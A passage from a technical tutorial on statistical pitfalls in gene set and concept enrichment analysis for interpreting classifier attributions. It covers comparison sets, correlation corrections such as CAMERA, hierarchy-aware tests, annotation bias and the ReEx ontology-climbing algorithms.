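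An empty result can also mean that the test failed to run. Bensmail used the web service g:Profiler, where a failed request produces no terms, just like a genuine null result. The 199 empty results against the filtered genes are genuine, because the script that produced them stops when a request fails.

### How often published analyses get this wrong

Bensmail reported the comparison set for each test, which is unusual. Wijesooriya and colleagues examined 235 enrichment analyses from a random sample of 186 open-access articles published in 2019. They found that 95% of over-representation analyses lacked an appropriate comparison set or did not describe one, and that 43% of analyses did not correct for multiple tests.

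The figures have different denominators. The 95% refers to the 197 analyses that used an over-representation test, of which only eight described an appropriate comparison set. The 43% matches the 94 analyses without false discovery rate control among the 221 that ran any statistical test. (Elsewhere the article says that 119 of the 221 described a correction. That leaves 102, or 46%, and the article does not explain the gap.)

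Most of the 95% are analyses whose articles did not define the comparison set, so the figure is not the share that used the wrong set. Some of those researchers may have used a suitable set without mentioning it. It is unlikely that most did, because some popular web tools do not accept a comparison set and many users paste in only a list of genes. The sample also covers only open-access articles, many of them from lower-ranked journals. But in a larger sample of 1,630 analyses, Wijesooriya and colleagues found almost no relation between an analysis's quality and its journal's rank.

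They also reanalysed seven public data sets to measure how much the choice of comparison set matters. In one, an experiment on liver cells detected 15,635 of 39,297 annotated genes. For each data set, they tested the same selected genes against the detected genes and against all annotated genes, then divided the number of terms significant in both tests by the number significant in either. This ratio averaged 0.44, so on average more than half of the terms depended on the comparison set. For over-representation tests, using the wrong set changed the results more than leaving out the correction for multiple tests.

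*Transcriptomics for Clinical and Experimental Biology Research* (2023) reports a similar exercise on real data, using 729 genes from a muscle study and four comparison sets. On average, the results were least significant with the set that best matched the genes that could have made the list. As in the examples of mammals and plants, the errors went in both directions. The other sets produced false categories, and the wrong choice also removed important pathways.

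It is unclear whether practice has improved since 2019. *Ten common mistakes that could ruin your enrichment analysis*, a guide from April 2026, still relies on the 95% and 43% figures, but describes them more carefully as failures to report what was done. *A practical guide to functional enrichment analysis*, from August 2026, says 75% of papers have methodological flaws, a figure it takes from an earlier publication. A newer count would be useful, particularly one limited to studies that explain classifiers, which often filter features before training.

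### Competitive and self-contained tests

Even with the right comparison set, an over-representation test answers only one kind of question. Goeman and Bühlmann (2007), in *Analyzing gene expression data in terms of gene sets*, distinguish two null hypotheses for a group of genes:

- The competitive null hypothesis is that genes in the group differ between two conditions at most as often as genes outside it.
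- The self-contained null hypothesis is that no gene in the group differs at all.

The over-representation test is competitive, meaning that "mammal" can be significant only if mammal words are selected at a higher rate than the rest of the vocabulary. Selecting more of the other words therefore weakens the result for "mammal". Goeman and Bühlmann borrow the phrase "zero-sum game" to describe this. A competitive test also cannot handle a term that covers every feature, because there are no other features to compare it with. If all 1,000 words were names of mammals, "mammal" could never be enriched, however heavily the model relied on them.

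A self-contained test uses only the genes in the term, so it needs no comparison set. In a simple version, we take a term with 40 genes and test each gene separately at the 5% level. If no gene differs and the genes are independent, about two should pass by chance, and six or more would pass only 1.4% of the time.

Self-contained tests nearly always yield more significant terms, since a single gene that differs makes their null hypothesis false. This can make them useless, as in Goeman and Bühlmann's example of comparing cancer with normal tissue. So many genes differ there that one would not expect the null hypothesis to hold for any group.

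The literal version is even worse for a classifier. The self-contained null hypothesis would be that the model uses no mammal words. Bensmail's logistic regressions give some weight to all 1,000 genes, because their penalty shrinks weights without removing them, so the null hypothesis is false for every term before anyone runs a test. A useful self-contained test of a classifier needs a standard for how much attribution a feature would get if there were nothing to learn.

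Goeman and Bühlmann also distinguish enrichment tests by what their p-values treat as random. Most tests treat the genes as a random sample, as if repeating the experiment meant measuring new genes in the same people. Repeating a real experiment means measuring the same genes in new people. Goeman and Bühlmann argue that p-values based on sampling genes are easy to misread, and that they can be far too small because they assume that genes are independent.

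GSEA's standard version is a hybrid in this scheme. Its score is competitive because it compares a term's genes with the others. But its p-value comes from shuffling the class labels, which breaks the link between the classes and every gene, so the null hypothesis is that no gene differs between the classes, inside the term or outside it. The preranked version draws random sets of genes, so its null hypothesis is competitive. The two versions therefore test different hypotheses, although they use the same score.

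### Random features or a retrained model

For the forum classifier, drawing random words keeps the trained model fixed and measures how unusual its top 50 words are among all sets of 50. Goeman and Bühlmann's objection about what is treated as random is weaker here than in biology, because someone describing one particular model is not trying to generalise to new posts, and the model's inputs are the whole population. The p-value can then measure how far mammals stand out in this model, though it still depends on treating the words as interchangeable, which they are not.

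Random draws do not account for the fact that some words, such as common ones, get large average attributions more easily than others. If mammal words are common, several could rank in the top 50 for a model that has learned nothing about pets.

Retraining on shuffled data can detect this. As in the standard version of GSEA, we shuffle the "pets" and "cars" labels and train a new classifier each time, but then we simply count the mammals among its top 50 words for "pets". After many repetitions the p-value is

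$$p = \frac{1 + b}{1 + B}$$

where *B* is the number of shuffles and *b* is the number of shuffled models with at least seven mammals. If shuffled models averaged five mammals instead of two, seven would no longer be remarkable. The drawback is again the cost, since even a p-value of 0.05 takes at least 19 shuffles. Also, the null hypothesis is that no word has anything to do with the class, so a small p-value shows that training on the real labels brought in more mammals, without showing that mammals stand out from the other words.

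Bensmail trained some of the tumour classifiers on shuffled labels. Their accuracy fell to 90.6%, below the 93.1% that a model would get by always predicting "tumour", and their attributions barely resembled those of the real models (a cosine similarity of at most 0.08, where 1 means the same direction). This is reassuring, but the comparison took the signs of the attributions into account. A gene with large attributions in both cases but a randomly varying sign would not have raised the similarity much, and it could still have reached the top 50 by absolute size. Less reassuringly, the clustering procedure that had divided the real models into groups by their attributions also found about two groups among the models trained on shuffled labels.

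In *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Classifiers for Neoantigen Immunogenicity Prediction*, González (2026) shuffled the inputs instead of the labels. The task is to predict which mutated protein fragments from a tumour will provoke an immune response, so that a personalised cancer vaccine can include them. The data set has only 199 fragments. Its columns include each fragment's source gene (173 different genes) and the variant of HLA, the molecule that displays the fragment on the cell's surface (31 variants).

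González trained twelve types of model and calculated each column's share of the total absolute SHAP value. The gene accounted for 69% to 82% of the total in five types, including logistic regression and a small neural network, but at most 4% in the six types built from decision trees, where HLA had the largest share.

González shuffled the gene, HLA and tumour-type columns among the fragments, refitted each model and recalculated the shares, and did this five times. Each gene still appeared as often as before, but the gene column could no longer carry information about the immune response.

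| Column and models | Real share divided by shuffled share |
| --- | --- |
| Gene, logistic regression | 1.00 |
| Gene, linear discriminant analysis | 1.04 |
| Gene, linear model fitted by stochastic gradient descent | 0.98 |
| Gene, neural network | 1.01 |
| Gene, support vector machine | 1.45 |
| HLA, six tree-based types | 2.31 to 4.30 |

In four of the five classifier types that ranked the gene first, a meaningless column received the same share as the real one. With 173 genes for 199 fragments, the weight for most genes depends on a single fragment, so changing the gene changes the prediction a lot whether or not genes matter. The exception was the support vector machine, which González discounts because its shuffled runs varied implausibly little.

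Removing columns and retraining led to the same conclusion. Removing the gene barely changed balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes), which went from 0.719 to 0.714 on average over the twelve types. Removing HLA as well lowered it to 0.629.

The control has three weaknesses. Five shuffles cannot give a p-value below 1/6, which may be why González reports ratios. The three columns were shuffled together and measured as shares of a total, so a change in one column's share can come from a change in another. A ratio near 1 also does not prove that a column is useless. In linear discriminant analysis, the most accurate type by this measure, HLA did no better than its shuffled copy either, but removing it after the gene column had been removed lowered the model's balanced accuracy from 0.713 to 0.649. The case against the gene column is convincing mainly because the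 shuffling and removal results agree.

González did not test concept terms, but the gene column resembles them because it also groups many features under one name. Inside the five types of model that ranked it first, the column is a group of 173 yes-or-no features, one per gene, and its share combines the effects of all of them. The summed attributions of the 40 mammal words could be large just because there are 40 of them, each with a weight that rests on a few posts. Comparing the total with those of random groups of 40 words would correct for the size of the group, but not for mammal words being rarer or more common than the rest. Correcting for that would require either random groups matched on frequency or models retrained on shuffled labels.

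## Correlated features, overlapping terms and uneven annotation

Even random groups matched on frequency would differ from the mammal words, which tend to occur in the same posts. A post about a dog, for example, often mentions a puppy or a cat. The over-representation test treats each selected word as a separate draw, so seven mammal words count as seven pieces of evidence even if a single accident of training caused all seven to be selected.

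Suppose the 1,000 words form groups, such as "dog" and "dogs", whose members always enter or leave the selected set together. Suppose also that each group contains either only words for mammals or none. A random selection would then draw whole groups instead of single words.

| Size of each group | What chance draws | Probability of seven or more mammals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 of 1,000 words | 0.0027 |
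| 2 | 25 of 500 pairs | 0.014 |
| 5 | 10 of 200 groups | 0.054 |

Grouping leaves the average at two mammals in every row but makes extreme draws more common, because the mammals are drawn several at a time. With groups of five, the usual formula gives a p-value of 0.0027 for a result that occurs by chance 20 times as often as that.

### How CAMERA corrects for correlation

Real features are only partly correlated, but a weak correlation is enough when a term is large. The average of *M* independent values has a variance of σ²/*M*, where σ² is the variance of a single value. If the values have an average pairwise correlation of ρ̄, this variance grows by a factor known as the variance inflation factor:

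$$\text{VIF} = 1 + (M-1)\,\bar\rho$$

For 40 mammal words with an average correlation of 0.05, the factor is 2.95. In the earlier PAGE example, correcting for this lowers *Z* from 2.5 to about 1.5 and raises the p-value from 0.011 to 0.14. For a term with 100 features and the same average correlation, the factor is 5.95, and an uncorrected test at the 5% level would give a false positive about 42% of the time.

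*Camera* (Wu and Smyth, 2012) found almost the same rate by simulation. Wu and Smyth generated data on 10,000 genes with no real differences between two groups of four samples, and gave 100 of the genes a correlation of 0.05 with one another. The set of 100 genes was significant at the 5% level in 37% to 42% of the simulated data sets under four existing tests, including PAGE and a rank-sum test.

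Their method, CAMERA, estimates the inflation factor from the data. It first removes the average differences between the experimental conditions, so that genes do not look correlated merely because they respond to the same condition. It then measures how far the term's genes still rise and fall together from sample to sample. The test statistic, as given in *A comparative study of topology-based pathway enrichment analysis methods*, is equivalent to

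$$t = \frac{\bar a_T - \bar a_{\text{rest}}}{s\sqrt{\dfrac{\text{VIF}}{M} + \dfrac{1}{N-M}}}$$

The numerator is the difference between the average score inside the term and the average outside it, and *s* is the pooled standard deviation. In the simulation above, CAMERA's false positive rate was 4.8%. It also lost little power when the genes were independent. In one such scenario, it detected a real change 70% of the time, compared with 72% for an uncorrected test.

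Features that share a term are usually correlated. In 94 breast tumours, Wu and Smyth found a positive average correlation in 96% of gene sets, even after removing the differences between tumour subtypes. The average correlation across all genes was close to zero. The correction can be drastic for a very large set. *Reduced Detection of Human Orphan Gene Transcripts in Disease Tissue* (2026) reports a set of 1,538 transcripts (RNA copies of genes) with an average correlation of 0.185. The inflation factor is 285, so the set carries as much information as 5.4 independent transcripts. According to the paper, this estimate may be too high because it is based on few samples.

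Strict correction can also hide real results. In *Recurrent functional misinterpretation of RNA-seq data caused by sample-specific gene length bias* (2019), CAMERA removed a false finding from each of seven data sets but missed the true one in two of them. Later versions of Wu and Smyth's software use a preset correlation by default instead of estimating one for each set. RDocumentation's *limma (version 3.28.14)* describes a preset of 0.01 as a compromise between strict error control and rankings that biologists can interpret. If the true correlation among 100 genes is 0.05, however, a preset of 0.01 leaves a false positive rate of about 26% at the 5% level. It seems better to report several settings, as *Dietary Responses in the Diabetic Brain* (2026) does with 0.01, 0.05 and estimated correlations.

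Applying CAMERA to attributions requires more care. *Principal component gene set enrichment (PCGSE)* points out that CAMERA assumes the genes' scores are about as correlated as the measurements themselves. This assumption is reasonable when the score is a difference between two groups of samples, but it may be wrong for attributions. A trained model can give "dog" a large attribution and "puppy" none because the two words occur together. Retraining the classifier on resampled posts would measure the correlation between attributions directly, but it would take many training runs.

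### Signals that fade under stricter null models

CAMERA changes the formula for the p-value. Another remedy is to make the random draws as correlated as the real features. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (Kendiukhov, 2026) shows how much the choice of null model can matter. In this study, an AI system proposed and tested 141 hypotheses about models trained on single-cell gene activity, mainly scGPT. The hypotheses concern the geometry of the models' internal representations, for example whether a gene lies close to the genes it regulates. The tests differ from enrichment tests but have the same problem, because genes that are active together tend to lie close together whether or not one regulates the other.

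One hypothesis concerned diffusion distance, which measures how easily a random walk between neighbouring genes leads from one gene to another. It improved the separation of regulatory pairs from other pairs by 0.017 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kendiukhov then grouped the pairs by how strongly the two genes were co-expressed (active in the same cells) and how many neighbours they had, and shuffled the "regulatory" labels only within groups. Against this null model, the improvement shrank to 0.008 and was no longer significant in two of the three tissue data sets.

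Of the 141 hypotheses, about 40 looked at least somewhat positive and about 27 survived their main null model. Fewer than 15 met the strictest standard, which was to beat every null model at once. At least 15 had large raw effects that vanished under strict controls. One was positive in all 24 tests before the controls were applied and in none of the six groups of tests afterward.

For the forum classifier, the equivalent test would compare the 40 mammal words with random groups of 40 words that occur together equally often. This is fairer than comparing them with unrelated words. But mammal words occur together because they share a subject, so the test would show only whether the model relies on that subject more than on other equally coherent subjects.

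### When one feature stands in for many

Correlation can also hide a term that matters. Suppose we retrain the forum classifier with a penalty that favours using few words. The classifier keeps "dog", "cat" and "hamster" and drops the other 37 mammal words, because posts that mention a puppy or a kitten nearly always mention a dog or a cat too. The selected set now contains three mammal words where two are expected, and the p-value is 0.32, even though the model may rely on mammals as heavily as before.

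A model that spreads its weight evenly can produce the same result. If five interchangeable words share an attribution of 0.04 equally, each gets 0.008, and all five may miss the cut-off. A ranked test can still detect them, but it cannot help much when the model uses only some of the words and gives the rest no weight.

Zheng and Bryson (2026), in *LaCoGSEA*, argue that attributions are a poor basis for enrichment analysis because attribution methods search for the smallest set of features sufficient for a prediction, whereas a biological pathway involves many genes that carry much the same information. They use an autoencoder, a network that compresses each sample's gene activity into a few numbers and then reconstructs the sample from them. For each number, they rank the genes by how strongly their activity correlates with it, and run GSEA on the ranking.

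They tested this on five data sets, each from a condition with known pathways, such as Alzheimer's disease. The known pathways had an average rank of 17.5 with their method, compared with averages from 44.7 to 77.0 with SHAP and DeepLIFT, another attribution method.

LaCoGSEA's autoencoder produces 64 numbers and therefore 64 rankings, and a pathway's score is its best rank in any ranking where it is significant. A pathway that is never significant gets a rank of 100. Zheng and Bryson also tested an ordinary comparison of patients with controls. Its average score was 73.6, but it found only 29% of the known pathways, against 95% for LaCoGSEA. If every missed pathway received the penalty rank of 100, those penalties account for 71 of the 73.6, and the pathways that the ordinary comparison did find had an average rank of about 9. The same calculation gives about 13 for LaCoGSEA. The average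 scores therefore mostly reflect how often each method found a pathway, and LaCoGSEA's 64 rankings give it more chances to find one than a single ranking would.

The comparison with SHAP is more informative because it uses the same autoencoder, but the explanation for the gap is untested. SHAP divides the credit among all the features rather than searching for a smallest sufficient set, and none of the three properties that Lundberg and Lee required favours short lists. The autoencoder's training included a penalty that pushes weights towards zero, so any sparsity in the attributions may come from the model.

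Finding a known pathway is also a different goal from describing a model. A ranking by correlation, like a ranking of the data, can put "puppy" near the top even if the classifier doesn't use it. The model in the study is an autoencoder, so the study's figures may not apply to classifiers.

### One signal reported under many terms

Under the ancestor rule, a selected "collie" counts towards "canine", "mammal" and "animal". One cluster of selected dog breeds can therefore make all three terms significant. Terms can also overlap when neither is an ancestor of the other. In *Avoiding the pitfalls of gene set enrichment analysis with SetRank*, Simillion, Liechti and colleagues (2017) found that half of all pairs of gene sets in one pathway database shared at least one gene. They object that an analysis meant to shorten a long list of genes often returns a long list of gene sets instead.

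Suppose that "canine" covers 12 words, 5 of them selected. It falls under "animal", which covers 60 words, 8 of them selected. "Animal" falls under "object", which covers 600 words, 31 of them selected. The table compares the ordinary test with two methods that use the hierarchy.

| Term | Words | Selected | Ordinary *p* | Elim *p* | Parent-child *p* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| animal | 60 | 8 | 0.0076 | 0.38 | 0.0078 |
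| mammal | 40 | 7 | 0.0027 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| canine | 12 | 5 | 0.00016 | 0.00016 | 0.017 |

*Improved scoring of functional groups from gene expression data* (Alexa, Rahnenführer and Lengauer, 2006) introduced elim, which tests the most specific terms first. When a term is significant, elim removes its features from all its ancestors before testing those ancestors. Here "canine" is significant, so elim removes its 12 words from "mammal". That leaves "mammal" with 28 words, two of them selected, and its p-value rises to 0.37.

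*Gene set enrichment analysis with topGO* (Alexa and Rahnenführer, 2008) shows the same effect in leukaemia data. The term "regulation of T cell activation" covers 19 genes, 12 of them selected, and has an ordinary p-value of 0.00000013. A narrower term for *positive* regulation covers 15 of those genes, including nine of the selected ones. Once elim removes those 15 genes, the broader term has four left, three of them selected, and its p-value rises to 0.0054.

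The result depends on the threshold at which elim removes features. Alexa and Rahnenführer's example uses 0.01. According to *Effect of Chemical Mutagens and Carcinogens on Gene Expression Profiles*, users typically divide 0.01 by the number of annotated terms. With 500 terms, the threshold would be 0.00002. "Canine" does not meet it, so "mammal" would keep its p-value of 0.0027. *Functional Abstraction as a Method to Discover Knowledge in Gene Ontologies* adds that elim can pick out terms that the ordinary test did not find significant. This can happen because removing selected features makes the remaining selected features rarer and therefore more surprising.

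A variant called weight reduces the influence of shared features instead of removing them. *Genome-wide patterns of local adaptation in Western European Drosophila melanogaster natural populations* describes it as finding the most significant term in each neighbourhood of the hierarchy, which may not be the most specific. *EnrichDO* extends the idea to an ontology of diseases. A gene annotated directly to a disease starts with a weight of 1, which falls by 0.1 for each level the annotation moves up.

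The parent-child method works in the other direction. Grossmann, Bauer and colleagues (2006), in *An Improved Statistic for Detecting Over-Represented Gene Ontology Annotations in Gene Sets*, compare each term with its parent instead of with the full comparison set. For "canine", the question becomes how often a random draw of seven of the 40 mammal words would include at least five canines:

$$p = \sum_{x=5}^{7} \frac{\binom{12}{x}\binom{28}{7-x}}{\binom{40}{7}} \approx 0.017$$

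If a term has several parents, the method pools their features. "Mammal" scores poorly on this test because 40 of the 60 animal words are mammals, so seven of the eight selected animals would often be mammals by chance. A drawback is that some terms can never become significant. If a term covers 39 of its parent's 40 words, its p-value cannot be lower than 1/40, or 0.025, whatever the model selects. Grossmann and colleagues found that many terms in yeast annotations have such a limit.

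So elim attributes the signal mainly to "canine", while the parent-child method gives its smallest p-value to "animal". Both results are correct, because the methods test different things. Elim tests whether a broad term adds anything to the narrower ones, and the parent-child method tests whether a narrow term adds anything to its parent. Neither method favours "mammal", which most readers would probably choose.

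### Judging all terms together

*GOing Bayesian* (Bauer, Gagneur and Robinson, 2010) proposed model-based gene set analysis, which considers all terms at once. It assumes that each term is either active or inactive, and that a feature is active if at least one of its terms is. The selected set reflects the active features with noise, including each inactive feature with probability α and missing each active one with probability β. The method looks for combinations of terms that explain the selected set well.

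Suppose α is 0.05 and β is 0.8. Activating "canine" multiplies the likelihood of the data by 0.2/0.05 = 4 for each selected canine and by 0.8/0.95 ≈ 0.84 for each unselected one. With five selected and seven unselected canines, the data become about 308 times as likely as with no active term, compared with 56 times for "mammal" alone and 9 times for "animal" alone. Once "canine" is active, adding "mammal" activates 28 more words, of which only two are selected. This multiplies the likelihood by 0.18, so the method favors "canine" alone over both terms. Its prior assumption that active terms are rare also penalizes every additional term.

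In practice, the method estimates α, β and the share of active terms from the data. In *Ontologizer 3*, Ramlow, Scholtes and colleagues (2026) describe a new version that samples many combinations of terms and reports how often each term is active. They tested it on simulated gene lists built from randomly chosen GO terms plus unrelated genes. Both the model-based method and the ordinary test recovered most of the chosen terms, but typically over 80% of the terms the model-based method reported were correct, compared with under 10% for the ordinary test.

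The gap overstates the model-based method's advantage for two reasons. Many of the ordinary test's incorrect terms overlap heavily with correct ones, so they are more redundant than misleading. The simulation also resembles the model-based method's assumptions, as Ramlow and colleagues acknowledge, so the method may do less well on real data. The model-based method still needs a cut-off between selected and unselected features, as Simillion and colleagues point out.

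A short list of terms is easier to read than a long one, but it contains no more information about the classifier. In the example, every method works from the same eight selected animal words. Printing those words next to each term would show readers that "canine" and "mammal" are largely the same finding, whichever method produced the list.

### Incomplete and uneven annotations

All of these tests take the annotations as given. If WordNet lacked half of the mammal words at random, "mammal" would cover 20 of the 1,000 words and perhaps three or four of the selected ones. The p-value would be 0.07 with three or 0.015 with four, instead of 0.0027, even though the model had not changed.

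Some features have no annotations at all. In Alexa and Rahnenführer's example, 279 of 2,400 genes have no molecular function term, and the software leaves them out of both the selected set and the comparison set. This is sensible because, as Grossmann and colleagues explain, a selected set that happens to contain unusually many annotated genes would otherwise make the topmost term and many terms below it look enriched. But the excluded features cannot contribute to any term, however heavily the model uses them.

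Annotation gaps that follow a pattern can create false findings. Common words, which already tend to rank high, may also have more complete annotations. Suppose the 500 most common words include 30 of the 40 recorded mammals and 40 of the 50 selected words. A random set with the same share of common words would then contain 40 × 30/500 + 10 × 10/500 = 2.6 mammals on average instead of two. Expected counts would rise in the same way for other well-annotated subjects. Comparing the selected set with random sets matched on word frequency would correct for this.

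Biological databases are unevenly annotated because researchers have studied some genes far more than others. Kendiukhov notes that the databases behind the 141 hypotheses have more records for well-studied gene families, so some negative results may only reflect missing records. Under the strictest standard, the evidence was strongest in immune tissue, possibly because immune cells regulate their genes in unusually distinct groups, or because immune genes are better annotated. Adding more annotation did not solve the problem. When the AI system added further annotation sources to its best-supported hypothesis, the raw effect grew from 0.094 to 0.134, but none of the test groups survived the null models, whereas all of them had before.

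Annotations also change over time. The software in Alexa and Rahnenführer's 2008 guide lists 14,598 biological process terms, whereas the 2026 release of GO has about 25,700. The same 50 genes can give different results in different years because the terms, their members and the number of tests change. An analysis should at least name the GO release it used, as *Dietary Responses in the Diabetic Brain* does.

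### Selected items that stand for many features

Some analyses select one kind of item and test another. MicroRNAs are short RNA molecules that reduce the output of particular genes, and each may target hundreds of genes. To interpret a list of microRNAs, researchers often collect the predicted target genes of every microRNA on the list and run an over-representation test on those genes. Bleazard, Lamb and Griffiths-Jones (2015), in *Bias in microRNA functional enrichment analysis*, showed that this method produces significant terms even for random lists of microRNAs.

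One example is a published list of 39 microRNAs with 10,057 predicted targets among 15,733 annotated genes. The term "ion transport" covers 327 of the annotated genes, so by the usual formula about 209 of them should be among the targets. But 39 microRNAs drawn at random target 250 of them on average, so a typical random draw gets a p-value of 0.0000006. One reason is that genes differ in the length of the region where microRNAs bind, and this length varies systematically between terms. Other terms have the opposite bias, and for the detection of smells a significant result is almost impossible.

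Bleazard and colleagues address this by drawing microRNAs at random, since those are what the experiment selected. For a list of 39 microRNAs, their program draws 39 at random a million times, finds the targets of each draw, and counts how often a term covers at least as large a share of those targets as it does of the real list's targets. They tested lists from 29 published human and mouse studies, all of which had reported several enriched terms. Only five of the 22 human lists and none of the seven mouse lists still had a significant term.

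The test can still find real enrichment. When Bleazard and colleagues chose eight microRNAs because they had many targets in one process, the test identified that process. A version that also counted how many times the microRNAs targeted each gene found significant terms for six more of the published lists. The corrected results therefore depend partly on the counting method, but most of the lists had no significant term in either version.

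The same problem arises for a classifier whose inputs are groups of features. Suppose the forum classifier used 100 topics, each a group of related words, and we tested all the words in its five most important topics. Drawing words at random would treat several hundred words as separate selections when there were only five. Each random draw should consist of five whole topics, just as the draws in the first table of this section consisted of whole groups of words.

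## Generalising important features by climbing an ontology

Ontology climbing replaces terms with broader ones. It requires a rule for when to stop, but no random draws. The choice of rule matters a great deal because almost any set of features falls under some very broad term. A standard rule from logic is to stop at the most specific description that covers every case.

### The least general generalisation

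Frisch and Page (1990), in *Generalization with Taxonomic Information*, use the example of two elephants, where Clyde loves Clyde's mother and Jumbo loves Jumbo's mother. Replacing the parts that differ with a variable gives "x loves x's mother", which covers both facts. "x loves y's mother" also covers them but is more general, because it would allow Clyde to love Jumbo's mother. "x loves x's mother" is the least general generalisation, a concept that Plotkin and Reynolds introduced in 1970.

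The definition in *Anti-unification and Generalization* (Cerna and Kutsia, 2023) requires the description to cover every case, meaning that filling in its variables can reproduce each one. It also requires that no other description covering every case be strictly more specific. For simple expressions like these, exactly one description qualifies, apart from the choice of variable names.

With a hierarchy of categories, there may be more than one most specific generalisation. Suppose two elephants, Clyde and Jumbo, are also circus animals and eat peanuts. "An elephant eats peanuts" and "a circus animal eats peanuts" both cover these facts. Neither is more specific, because neither category contains the other. Frisch and Page's algorithm therefore returns a set of generalisations instead of a single one.

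When the cases are ontology terms, the least general description that covers them is their lowest shared ancestor. For "collie" and "hamster" it is "mammal". Here too, there can be several such descriptions. Resnik, in *Using Information Content to Evaluate Semantic Similarity in a Taxonomy*, gives the example of nickel and gold, which WordNet places under both "metal" and "chemical element". This is likely to be common in GO, since the version that Stepišnik Perdih and colleagues used for ReEx has 44,700 terms and 91,526 links, or about two upward links per term.

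A least general generalisation of all 50 "pets" words would be useless. The words include "leash" and "vet" as well as animal names, and even "object" covers only 31 of them, so a term that covers all 50 must be broader still and is probably the root. ReEx avoids this by allowing several terms per class and using the other classes to decide how far to generalise each term.

### From training data to starting terms

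ReEx is short for "Reasoning from Explanations". It has six steps:

1. Rank the features by their mutual information with the class, and keep the top *k*.
2. Split the examples into ten parts. Train the model ten times, each time leaving out one part, and calculate SHAP values for the examples left out.
3. For each class, average each feature's SHAP values over the correctly classified examples.
4. Lower a threshold until at least *n* features have averages above it.
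5. Look up the terms annotated to those features. These are the class's starting terms.
6. Climb from the starting terms until no further move is acceptable.

Mutual information measures how much a feature reduces uncertainty about the class. If half the forum posts are about pets and half are about cars, the uncertainty is one bit. A word that appears in 40% of "pets" posts and 5% of "cars" posts reduces it by 0.14 bits. "Collie" appears in 1% of "pets" posts and no others, so it reduces the uncertainty by only 0.005 bits and could easily be lost at this step.

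Stepišnik Perdih and colleagues chose this measure for its speed and call it "myopic" because it judges each feature alone. A feature that matters only in combination with another can score zero and be removed before the model is trained. The filter also uses the class labels, so part of the selection happens before there is any model to explain. In the tests of ReEx, *k* was 100 or 5,000. At 5,000, the filter removed nothing from six of the nine data sets, because those six had fewer than 5,000 features.

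The threshold in step 4 had a step size of 0.975, which presumably means that each step multiplies it by 0.975. The minimum of ten used in the tests is less clear. It applies to features in the description of the method, but to "terms used for reasoning" in the test settings. The difference matters because ten genes would have about 148 annotations on average, whereas a single gene could supply ten terms.

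After climbing the ontology, ReEx joins a class's final terms with "and" to form a logical statement. The "and" may not hold literally, because none of the six steps checks that any one example has all the terms.

### Selective staircase

ReEx offers two algorithms for the climb. The faster one, Selective staircase, moves terms up one level at a time. In each pass it collects the parents of a class's current terms and calculates a ratio for each parent *t*:

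$$r(t) = \frac{\text{number of other classes' starting terms under } t}{\text{number of other classes' starting terms}}$$

If the ratio is no higher than a threshold the user chooses, the parent replaces its children in the class's terms. Otherwise the children stay, unless another of their parents is acceptable. The algorithm repeats this for every class until no class's terms change.

Stepišnik Perdih and colleagues illustrate this with a small graph. Term 0 is the root, with terms 1, 2 and 3 directly below it. Term 4 is under 1, terms 5 and 6 are under 2, and term 8 is under 3. The green class starts with term 4 and the red class with terms 5, 6 and 8.

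With a threshold of zero, a parent is acceptable only if no starting term of the other class lies under it. In the first pass, term 4 moves up to term 1, terms 5 and 6 to term 2, and term 8 to term 3. In the second pass, the only parent left is the root, which covers starting terms of both classes, so the algorithm rejects it and stops with term 1 for green and terms 2 and 3 for red.

Stepišnik Perdih and colleagues describe ReEx as working in a "least general generalization-like manner", but Selective staircase is closer to the opposite because it finds the *most* general terms that the other classes allow. The least general generalisation of term 8 on its own is term 8, but the algorithm moves it to term 3 because nothing in the green class prevents this. For the forum classifier, if no selected "cars" word is an animal, "collie" and "hamster" move past "mammal" to "animal" and then to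 whatever lies just below "object".

A threshold above zero makes the rule less fragile. If "jaguar" is one of 50 selected "cars" words and each has one starting term, the ratio for "mammal" is 1/50, or 0.02. A threshold of 0.2, which the tests also used, would therefore allow "mammal".

However, the ratio does not depend on how many of the class's own terms lie under the parent. With a threshold of 0.2, a term could cover ten of the 50 "cars" words and only one "pets" word, and still be accepted as a description of "pets". The rule is even looser when there are more classes. If four classes have equally many starting terms, each of the other three contributes only a third of their combined total. A threshold of 0.4, the highest tested, would then accept a term that covers every starting term of another class. Six of the nine data sets had at least four classes.

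The opposite problem arises when two classes share starting terms. The tests used absolute SHAP values, so a gene that separates two classes could well be among the top features of both. With a threshold of zero, its terms cannot climb, because every parent covers a starting term of the other class. They also stay in both classes' lists, because the algorithm checks only parents, not the starting terms.

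Generalisation also depends on which relations count as links to a parent. Stepišnik Perdih and colleagues deliberately used all the relations in their version of GO, including "regulates" and "negatively regulates", to show that ReEx can run without human intervention. The ancestor rule does not hold for regulation links, so a gene that suppresses cell division can end up under "cell division".

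### Ancestry

The other algorithm, Ancestry, moves terms up only in pairs. For each term in a class's set, it picks another term from the set at random and finds their lowest common ancestor. The ancestor is acceptable if

$$\frac{r}{d \cdot w} < \frac{1}{2}$$

Here *r* is the same ratio as before, *d* is the number of links between the ancestor and the nearer of the two terms, and *w* is a weight chosen by the user. The algorithm adds each acceptable ancestor to the set. At the end of each pass, it removes the terms it merged, and it stops when a pass changes nothing.

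In the small graph, Stepišnik Perdih and colleagues set the weight to 0.000001, which in effect requires a ratio of zero. The green class has only one term, so it has no pair to merge. In the red class, terms 5 and 6 can merge into term 2. Term 8 cannot merge with either because the only ancestor it shares with them is the root.

Whether 5 and 6 merge depends on the random choices. Each picks the other with probability 1/2 and term 8 otherwise. They merge if at least one picks the other, which happens with probability 3/4. If both pick term 8, neither class changes during the first pass, so the algorithm stops with its initial classes.

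| | Green | Red |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting terms | 4 | 5, 6, 8 |
| Selective staircase | 1 | 2, 3 |
| Ancestry, probability 3/4 | 4 | 2, 8 |
| Ancestry, probability 1/4 | 4 | 5, 6, 8 |

Ancestry is closer to least general generalisation, because each new term is the lowest one that covers some pair of terms. It also does not generalise an isolated term, so a single stray feature cannot produce a broad term. Stepišnik Perdih and colleagues suggest that this could make it more robust to noise. However, two runs on the same model can give different explanations. Reporting how often each term appears over several runs would show readers which terms are stable.

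Multiplying both sides of the acceptance rule by *d* · *w* gives *r* < *d* · *w* / 2, so the rule, strangely, allows more overlap with other classes the further a merge climbs. The table shows the limit on the ratio for the weights used in the tests.

| Weight | Climb of 1 link | 2 links | 4 links | 7 links |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.000001 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
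| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.60 | none |
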